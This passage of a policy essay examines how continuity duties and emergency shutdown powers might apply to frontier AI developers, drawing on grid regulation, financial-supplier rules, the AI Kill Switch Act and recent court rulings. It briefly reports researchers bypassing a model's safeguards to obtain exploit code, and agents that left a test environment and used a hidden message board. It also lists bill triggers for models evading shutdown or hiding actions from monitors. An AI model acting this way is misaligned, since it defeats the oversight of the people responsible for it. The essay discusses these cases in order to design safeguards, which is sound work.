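On November 18, 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A business that paid for one as a backup to the other could have lost both. Buying from two developers satisfies N-1 only if they don't depend on the same third company.

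*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu et al., 2025) examined incidents recorded by the developers themselves. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but its failures took longer to fix. Each company decides what counts as an incident and when it ends, so the accuracy of the comparison depends on those decisions. The availability percentages on developers' status pages have the same weakness. Some business contracts promise 99.9% availability, but the usual remedy for missing that target is a credit on the customer's bill.

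Wide use of these services is easier to show than dependence on them. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, two-thirds of doctors said they used some form of AI at work, largely for paperwork. The same year, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms used AI. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all those the firms named. A bank can manage for a day without a chatbot that helps staff draft emails, but it may have to stop payments if it loses the model that screens them for fraud.

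How long a customer needs to leave a supplier may be the best evidence of its dependence. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The government apparently thought that stopping immediately would do too much damage.

Developers also withdraw models on purpose. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It has also promised to preserve the weights of its public models, so it could bring one back, though not quickly unless computing power was available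 to run it.

These notice periods are voluntary. A company that has built software around one model must test any replacement, because the same instructions can produce different results with a new model. Sixty days may be enough for a customer-service chatbot but not for a hospital system that needs clinical testing.

### The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order, not an equipment failure, caused the longest interruption of a leading model in this period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access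 to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 was disabled. But this is the company's account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

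Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's services on July 1. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to get access later. Until July 7, many subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

The restored service also differed slightly from the original. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. A carrier that made such a change to a telephone service might need permission, because Section 214 covers impairing a service as well as withdrawing it.

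The models were unavailable for about 19 days, or 456 hours. At 99.9% availability, a service would take this long to use up that much downtime:

456 ÷ 8.76 ≈ 52 years

A continuity duty on Anthropic would not have prevented any of this, because the company was obeying the government. The duty might have helped if it had required preparation. A developer that already knew which accounts belonged to verified American hospitals, utilities and agencies could have kept those accounts open while blocking the rest, and the partial approval of June 26 suggests that the government would accept such a division. Verification reduces privacy, so it makes more sense for organizations that ask for critical status than for every user.

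Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a statute with a fair and transparent process. OpenAI had a similar but milder experience when Washington asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems found. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a user who lost access without warning would also have reason to want a clearer process.

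### The rules for banks' suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in imposing continuity duties on technology companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, mainly binds banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms must test their systems, report major technology incidents and keep a register of their suppliers.

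DORA also reaches suppliers through those firms' contracts. When a technology service supports a critical function, the contract must include an exit plan with a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. An AI developer that sells such a service to a European bank has to accept these terms even if no regulator has designated it. These terms are the closest equivalent to Section 214 for AI, and they don't require an official to approve each withdrawal.

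European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, based on how many important institutions depend on it and how easily they could replace it. One of three EU financial authorities then oversees the supplier directly. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be:

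$13 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 ≈ $356,000 a day

Over six months that comes to about $65 million. The supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That threat is credible against a small supplier but less credible against one that every large bank depends on, because the order would cause the interruption the law is meant to prevent.

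The first list of designated suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Cloud, a sister company of the frontier developer that makes Gemini, sells access to the Gemini models and was listed as a cloud provider. The authorities update the list every year, and OpenAI and Anthropic are plausible additions because their sales to banks are growing.

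Britain's version also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates "critical third parties" on the advice of the financial regulators. A designated company must map the resources behind its important services, test its response to severe disruption, report incidents and plan for ending a service in an orderly way. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated no companies, and neither regime had designated a specialist AI developer. A parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

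The British requirement to plan for the end of a service would work well for model retirements. But both regimes protect the financial system, so they benefit a hospital only if it shares a supplier with a bank. Neither regime was written for a supplier that needs to stop its own product because the product has become dangerous.

### Cutting off some customers to protect the rest

Grid operators resolve the conflict between continuity and safety by load shedding, or disconnecting some customers. When demand exceeds supply, the current's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. If operators don't shed load in time, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies.

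Texas came close to losing its entire grid this way on February 15, 2021. Extreme cold had shut down power plants and the gas wells that supplied them. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and if it had stayed there for nine, many more generators would have disconnected. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut demand, eventually by 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. A collapse of the whole grid could have left Texans without power for weeks.

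The utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that nobody would be without power for long. But they couldn't cut circuits serving hospitals and other critical customers, and too few other circuits remained to rotate the cuts among. They also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel available to power plants. FERC and NERC found both problems in their joint inquiry later that year.

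An AI developer would need a similar list, which would be harder to compile. The developer may not know that a hospital uses its model, because the hospital may have bought a product from a software company that rents the model from a cloud provider. Customers and the companies in between would therefore have to register critical uses. If every customer claimed to be critical, the list would be useless, which nearly happened with Texas's protected circuits.

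In load shedding, grid operators cut off some customers to protect service for the rest. An AI developer that ran short of computing power could likewise cut off casual users to keep hospitals running. But if criminals were using a model to write malicious code, cutting off half of its honest users wouldn't stop them. It would be more useful to disable the function being misused or suspend the criminals' accounts.

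The closest AI equivalent to a reserve power plant is an older model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system already sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A developer could switch a whole service to an older model in the same way.

Switching to an older model protects people only if that model lacks the problem. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws in the Amazon report, so switching to it would not have removed the ability that worried the government. If the fault is in the company's network or at a supplier such as Cloudflare, the older model will also be unreachable. If a thief has copied the weights, stopping the developer's service does not affect the copy.

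Fallback also needs spare capacity. Suppose five developers each carry an equal share of demand. If one stops and its users spread evenly among the other four, each of the four has to handle a quarter more than before. To absorb that, every developer would have to run normally at no more than:

1 ÷ 1.25 = 80% of its capacity

Idle chips are expensive, and developers have little reason to keep a fifth of theirs free for a rival's customers. Without that reserve, an outage at one developer could spread to the others. Claude and the search service Perplexity both failed within hours of a ChatGPT outage on June 4, 2024, possibly because users had moved to them, though nobody established the cause. Reserving capacity only for critical users would cost far less. Those users would also have to test the backup beforehand, because a hospital that moved its drug checks to an untested model might get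 wrong answers, which can be worse than getting none.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main proposal for emergency shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the technical capability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it, or suspend particular accounts. The department could order a company to use these capabilities after a "covered incident".

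The bill lists four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage; a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

When writing its rules, the department would have to consider graduated responses, such as a company slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether each step could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions are sensible, and few other AI bills deal with fallback.

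But they apply to the rules under which companies must prepare, not directly to an emergency order. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Nothing expressly requires the department to weigh the harm to people who depend on the model, or to try an earlier version first. The company must warn users of the order as far as practicable, but only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the company loses that appeal, though it can still go to court.

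The order also has no expiry date, so a temporary shutdown could become permanent without a further decision. A better law would make each order lapse after a short period unless the department published new findings, and would let affected hospitals and utilities present evidence.

The triggers are too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. Read literally, the loss-of-control clause could cover an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut while tidying a spreadsheet. Yet the bill excludes events during red-teaming "or other structured testing", and the July break-in began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the model involved was also unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill might still apply, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the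 agents had left theirs. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the agent also used one of OpenAI's GPT models. But a law written in response to an incident should clearly cover it.

Timing creates two further gaps. The department can use its emergency power only after an incident has occurred, even if it has strong evidence that one is imminent. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, new models such as Fable 5, which didn't exist in 2025, would be exempt in their first months, when their developers know least about them. The department could close this second gap when it updates the definitions, as the bill requires it to do every year.

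Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, far more than the penalties in the state AI laws. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was higher, averaging about $36 million a day, but that is before expenses. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, so open defiance seems unlikely.

As of late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, wanted it passed before the end of the year.

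A rival bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would also require a kill switch but let the companies control it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. A rule for developers would not require doctors to build anything, but their software could stop working if a developer used its own switch, and neither bill guarantees them a backup.

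Kennedy's approach is fast because the company sees the problem first. In June, though, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after finding the agents' message board. A company can also lose a lot of revenue by shutting down its main product. It makes sense to let the developer act alone, and to let the government act when the developer won't.

### Orders to keep running

A government can misuse emergency powers to keep a service running as well as to shut it down. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Energy Department to order a power plant to operate temporarily in wartime or another emergency, without prior notice or a hearing. For decades the department acted only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked, usually because of a storm or a heat wave. Most orders lasted from a few hours to less than 90 days.

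On May 23, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant open, about a week before the plant was due to close. The company had planned the closure for years and had bought a gas plant to help replace Campbell. The state's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure, and nobody responsible for the region's power had asked for the order. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law essay, calls it the first such order that the department had issued on its own initiative.

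The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at short notice. By the end of 2025 it had lost $135 million, the difference between the plant's costs and its sales of power:

$135 million ÷ 222 days ≈ $608,000 a day

Customers will probably pay most of this cost. The department issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado, including a Colorado unit that was broken at the time.

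The department argued that the region faced a power shortage. This argument had some basis, since NERC had warned that the region's reserves were running low, and data centers are adding demand quickly. But a shortage that may develop over several years is a planning problem, mainly for the states.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Michigan and threw out the first Campbell order. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the judges limited the department's emergency power to cases where inadequate supply risks substantial harm and the department in particular, not the states, must act immediately. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes their view that the department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent federal intervention.

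The plant remains open despite the ruling, under an emergency measure that Congress meant to be temporary but that has now lasted a year and a half. On November 13 the department issued a seventh order for Campbell, whose owner had spent more than $300 million to keep it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*). States led by West Virginia have asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakens the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

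Something similar could happen with AI. During the February 2026 dispute, defense officials reportedly threatened to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies' output for national defense. An agency that depended on an old model might likewise order its developer not to retire it. Keeping the model running would tie up chips, and its safeguards would fall behind new methods of attack. It would be much worse to order a developer to run a model it had stopped for safety reasons, a danger with no close equivalent in coal plants.

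The Campbell case suggests that a time limit is weak protection when officials can renew an order indefinitely. An AI law should let the government delay a model's planned retirement only if an affected customer asks, only once, and at the government's expense. It should never let the government force a developer to restart a model during a safety shutdown.

### A specimen order of priority

A rule that settled these conflicts in advance would spare engineers from having to work them out during an emergency. Call it SVC-001-1, after the earlier specimens:

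| Event | What the developer does | What critical users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault or overload | Restores service, starting with critical users | Reserved capacity, on an older model if necessary |
| Someone bypasses the safeguards on one function | Disables that function | Everything else |
| An agent gets past a control meant to contain it | Stops the agents and cancels their credentials | Answers to questions, without access to outside systems |
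| A model evades an instruction to shut down | Stops the model everywhere | An older model without the same fault, or another developer's |
| Planned retirement | Gives 180 days' notice | The old model until that date, and early access to its replacement |

The continuity duty would apply in full to the first and last rows, and the developer could be fined for breaking it. In the other three rows, shutdown would come first. A developer that stopped a service in good faith would owe no penalty, but it would have to send the regulator its reasons within 24 hours.

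That exemption is easy to abuse, because a developer could label an embarrassing equipment failure a safety shutdown. Many electricity regulators have a similar exemption for storms. They leave "major event days" out of SAIDI so that a hurricane doesn't make a well-run utility look careless, and they use a statistical test to decide which days qualify. AI shutdowns will be too rare for a statistical test, so an independent reviewer would have to examine each one afterwards. The regulator should publish the lost hours with and without the exempted events.

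The second row would have applied in June 2026. The government could have ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5's cybersecurity functions and leave the rest running while the company trained its new classifier. Most users would have kept access to the model. But a partial shutdown would have satisfied the government only if it trusted Anthropic to separate cybersecurity from ordinary programming, and the new classifier's false alarms show how hard that is. Developers would need to build and test partial shutdowns before an emergency, just as utilities decide in advance which circuits to cut.

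## Designing the regime to survive in court

A developer facing a shutdown order, or a large fine for ignoring one, would have the money and motive to sue. Congress wrote Section 215 in 2005, before most of the rulings a judge would now apply. Its procedures protect well against some of the likely objections and poorly against others.

### Who has the final say

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless an agency supervises that body and keeps the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

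In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the modern version of that ruling, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to estimate how much money an FCC subsidy program for phone and internet service needs. The arrangement was lawful because the FCC kept the final "decision-making authority", as the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* summarizes the ruling.

Horse racing is a closer comparison, because writing safety rules and punishing people who break them is a much greater power than estimating costs. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could check whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute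 but had to accept policy choices it disagreed with. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the authority's rules, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) agreed in June that this had solved the rulemaking problem.

The same opinion struck down the law's enforcement provisions. The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could open investigations, subpoena evidence, search premises, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's approval. The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reports the court's complaint that the FTC could review enforcement actions only after the authority had taken them.

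The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC has the final say over enforcement as well. The Supreme Court had told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and they drew opposite conclusions from it. In its commentary *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

The Fifth Circuit's position is somewhat persuasive, because a search or subpoena burdens a company even if the agency later cancels the fine. But an agency that can rewrite the rules can also require its own approval before any search. The Sixth Circuit's reading seems closer to *Consumers' Research*. Even so, a designer should plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter position, since a developer headquartered in Texas could probably sue there.

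Timing also decided *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the brokerage case. The D.C. Circuit let FINRA's proceeding continue and objected only to FINRA expelling a broker before SEC review, because the broker could be out of business by the time the SEC ruled.

| | FERC over NERC | FTC over the racing authority | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agency approve rules before they bind? | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
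| Can the agency change a rule itself? | No, it can only remand it or order a new draft | Yes, since Congress amended the law | Not specified |
| Can the agency review a penalty before it takes effect? | Yes | No, only afterwards | No penalties specified |

The grid regime's enforcement process is well protected against legal challenge because FERC can step in before a NERC penalty takes effect. Section 215 also gives NERC no power to issue subpoenas or search premises. NERC's auditors start investigations without asking FERC, so a company could still raise the Fifth Circuit's objection, but its case would be weaker than the one against the horseracing authority.

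The weaker point is that FERC cannot edit a standard. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that some courts have suggested the supervising agency must be able to change a private body's rules. FERC can reasonably answer that it can reject a standard for being against the public interest, whereas the FTC had no comparable power over racing rules in 2022. A new statute could remove this legal doubt by letting the agency amend the private body's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. Thomas would limit this power to the private body's assigned subjects, so that a politically motivated agency could not use it to take over the drafting.

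Hassabis calls his proposed body "federally overseen" and would have it work with agencies and the national laboratories on sensitive tests. He does not say which agency would approve the tests or hear an appeal from a developer that failed one. Such gaps are to be expected in a short public proposal, but judges would look at these points. Once the tests became mandatory, a model that failed them could not be sold in the United States. For a developer with one main product, that resembles expulsion from the brokerage industry, and *Alpine* suggests that a private body should not be able to impose it alone. The body could instead report its results to an agency, which would decide whether to block the release.

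Developers might also object that their rivals were regulating them. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about racing, holding that the law did not violate due process by putting people with financial interests in charge of their competitors. The claim would be more plausible in frontier AI, an industry of about five companies. Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

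### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal "Suits at common law". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court ruled this way because civil penalties exist to punish, courts historically used juries when imposing such penalties, and securities fraud closely resembles an old common-law claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

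Phone carriers soon tried to use the ruling against the FCC, which had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine and another upheld Verizon's. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court resolved the conflict in the FCC's favour, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*

The FCC won because its fines don't bind anyone. A carrier can decline to pay. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. In the meantime, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the carrier in other proceedings. The FCC may consider the underlying facts again, but the carrier can contest them afresh. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines from a person's wages or tax refund.

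An FCC fine is closer to a formal accusation. The carriers had not understood this and paid their fines before they sued. The one dissenting justice agreed with the majority about the right to a jury trial but would have returned the carriers' money.

Section 215 provides no jury trial when NERC imposes a penalty and FERC upholds it. The company can go to an appeals court, which has no jury and accepts FERC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Few companies have had reason to challenge the lack of a jury, since nearly all cases settle and a company that settles gives up any claim to one. A frontier developer facing a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars would be much more likely to contest it.

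FERC could defend the procedure by invoking the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide some kinds of cases without a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court applied it to fines for breaking federal workplace safety rules, because those rules did not come from common law. A rule that keeps branches 4.3 feet from a power line is similarly technical. But in *Jarkesy* the Court cautioned judges against reading the exception too broadly, and it has never fully defined the exception.

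Drafters have a legal reason to prefer specific standards, because an agency would have a better chance of enforcing them without a jury. The duty of care that senators considered in September, with its test of reasonable steps, looks a lot like negligence, which juries have decided for centuries. There is less resemblance in a specific rule, such as a requirement to remove a former employee's access within 24 hours.

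Congress could avoid the uncertainty by copying the FCC's procedure. The Congressional Research Service points out that FERC already uses a similar procedure for hydropower. If a dam's owner refuses to pay a penalty within 60 days, FERC must sue, and the court reviews the law and the facts from the beginning. Opponents had challenged that procedure too, and the court paused the case to wait for the AT&T decision.

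The drawback is that companies could refuse to pay small fines with little risk of being sued. The Justice Department might not spend months preparing a trial over a penalty like the $102,000 that Orange and Rockland Utilities paid. This matters less for AI, where a regulator would oversee few companies and could reserve lawsuits for serious violations. Congress could also let the agency use its own lawyers, or let each company choose between a quick agency hearing and a jury trial, as some members proposed after *Jarkesy*. A company that chose the hearing would waive its right to a jury.

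Having a private body set the fine would probably not avoid the Seventh Amendment jury right. The nondelegation doctrine requires an agency to make the final decision, and the fine becomes more clearly a government penalty the more clearly the agency adopts it as its own. To satisfy both requirements, the private body could investigate and propose an amount, and the agency could then review the record and issue a non-binding order. The developer could pay or wait for a jury trial.

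*Jarkesy* concerned a fine, whereas orders to do something or to stop historically came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. An agency therefore has a stronger claim to act without going to court when it freezes a release or requires a mitigation plan than when it imposes a fine. Judges have treated orders to give up the profit from a violation as equitable when they take only what the violator gained, and as penalties when they take more.

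### An overseer the president can dismiss

Congress gave FERC's five commissioners fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for neglect or misconduct, so that technical decisions would not depend on the White House. It gave the FTC's commissioners the same protection. President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without claiming they had done anything wrong, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

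The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people exercising it. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and files lawsuits, and the majority counted each of these as executive power. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected commissioners for 90 years. In their view, an official who is free of the president tends to depend more on Congress rather than become neutral. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution never mentions removal, and that independent commissions date back to 1887.

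The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists FERC among the agencies with similar protections, which it describes as now on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency could not claim. But agencies keep the powers Congress gave them, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains, so FERC can still approve standards and review penalties.

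In a design like NERC's, the nondelegation cases require a government agency to make the final decisions, and *Slaughter* puts that agency under the president. Only the private body's drafting and investigating stay outside the president's direct control.

Thomas regards that remaining freedom as the main attraction of a self-regulatory body. He would give its board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. This arrangement works only if courts treat the board as private. Under a 1995 ruling about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it for public purposes and the government has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found the racing authority private under that ruling. The SEC appoints the members of the board that oversees auditors, and in 2010 the Supreme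 Court treated that board as part of the government and struck down one layer of its members' protection from removal.

An AI body should therefore choose its own directors, as NERC does. Thomas would also let the supervising agency veto candidates. A veto is weaker than a power to appoint, but a court might treat the two as equivalent if the agency used its veto often enough to control who sat on the board. A more basic objection is that the *Slaughter* majority distrusted just this kind of board, one that has great influence over an important industry and that no elected official can dismiss. The Court has not said whether its reasoning extends to bodies outside the government.

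Congress can still make it harder for a president to use the agency carelessly. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority voting requirements, which could force the president's party to win over a commissioner from the other party. The law would have to base the supermajority on the total number of seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise a president could dismiss the opposing commissioners and let the rest meet the requirement.

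Such rules can also stop an agency from acting. FERC needs three commissioners to act, and for six months in 2017 it had too few, so major decisions had to wait. An AI agency in that position could not approve an urgent standard. Thomas's other safeguards are less likely to cause delays in an emergency. He would require the agency to take public comment when it asked for a rule, to give reasons for its own rules and to defend disputed ones in court.

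### Agreements among competitors

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if two developers agree to delay theirs, they limit what customers can buy, and a good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on its members bidding against each other on price, which the association said prevented unsafe buildings. The justices refused to weigh the safety argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

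The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. They remain free to compete if they tell rivals about a software flaw or publish a test that each company may use or ignore. An agreement on release dates or how capable a model may be is much closer to a limit on output.

Companies have used private standards bodies to block competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that writes a widely used model electrical code. The recruits then voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers had no antitrust immunity, even though many states routinely turned the code into law. Large AI developers could similarly vote for a test that a smaller rival could not afford to run.

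Section 215 contains no antitrust exemption, but a utility that trims its trees to the distance FERC requires is obeying the law, so it doesn't need an agreement with neighbouring utilities. FERC must also make its own judgment of a standard's effect on competition. Courts sometimes block antitrust suits over conduct that a federal agency closely supervises, as the Supreme Court did in 2007 for banks that sold newly issued shares. Companies have less protection while they are drafting a standard, which is why NERC has antitrust guidelines for its meetings.

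AI developers have no such protection. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 12, Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions worth less. They trace it to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers mentioned the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

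The suit's obvious weakness is that companies can say similar things in public without agreeing to anything. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a commitment, and that a slowdown happened and harmed subscribers. But an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten and public, so a public proposal that other companies publicly accept could still be illegal. The industry accord of September 29 would be easier to prove as an agreement, and any dispute about it would be about whether its terms restrain competition.

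The plaintiffs' lawyers accept that each company may slow down alone. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law generally protects such requests. The complaint's legal distinction is therefore between limits that rivals set together and limits that the government imposes, which is roughly the difference between NERC before and after 2007.

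Hassabis's plan starts with voluntary cooperation and could include a coordinated slowdown. Without a statute, that slowdown could expose every participant to a suit like this one. If Congress passed a statute, the supervising agency could order the slowdown itself, and the developers would not need to agree on one.

Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Thomas wants the statute to include an exception for safety coordination. The argument for it is that lawyers otherwise advise companies to say nothing to each other, even about a shared danger. But about five companies dominate the market, and the risk is that regular private meetings could help them protect their position. An exception that covered only agreements the agency had approved in advance, and excluded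 any about prices or customers, would largely address both concerns.

### What an executive order cannot do

In August, The Information reported on a draft of the administration's plan for an AI regulator. The plan, now stalled, relied on an executive order. A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command private companies.

| Task | Executive order | Statute |
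|---|---|---|
| Test models with the developers' consent | Yes | Yes |
| Require safety standards in government contracts | Largely | Yes |
| Make a private body's rules binding on every developer | No | Yes, with agency approval |
| Create new fines and a procedure for collecting them | No | Yes |
| Protect joint safety work from antitrust suits | Only by using an existing law | Yes |
| Override state AI laws | Not by itself | Yes |
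| Remain in force under the next president | Only if that president keeps it | Until Congress changes it |

The government can use existing laws to extend an order's reach, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. Thomas suggests using existing law more cooperatively. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical goods. Thomas would use it to set up an early version of the AI body, which would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. Agencies could then buy only from developers that followed the guidelines.

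That would be quicker than waiting for Congress, and it would give the September plaintiffs less to challenge, because officials would supervise the companies' discussions. But a developer could still leave the agreement whenever its terms became expensive. Losing federal contracts might deter only companies that earn a large share of their revenue from the government.

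## Judging whether the regime works

A regime that survives every lawsuit may still do little to prevent disasters. The grid's standards have been binding since June 2007, so there are almost two decades of results to examine. The results look good for transmission lines and much worse for power plants in cold weather.

### What NERC's figures show

NERC reviews the state of the bulk power system every year. *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (NERC, 2025) reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe, and that operators were restoring the system faster. The next review, in June 2026, again found measurable improvements. But NERC also warned that new risks were reducing the margin for error, according to the American Public Power Association.

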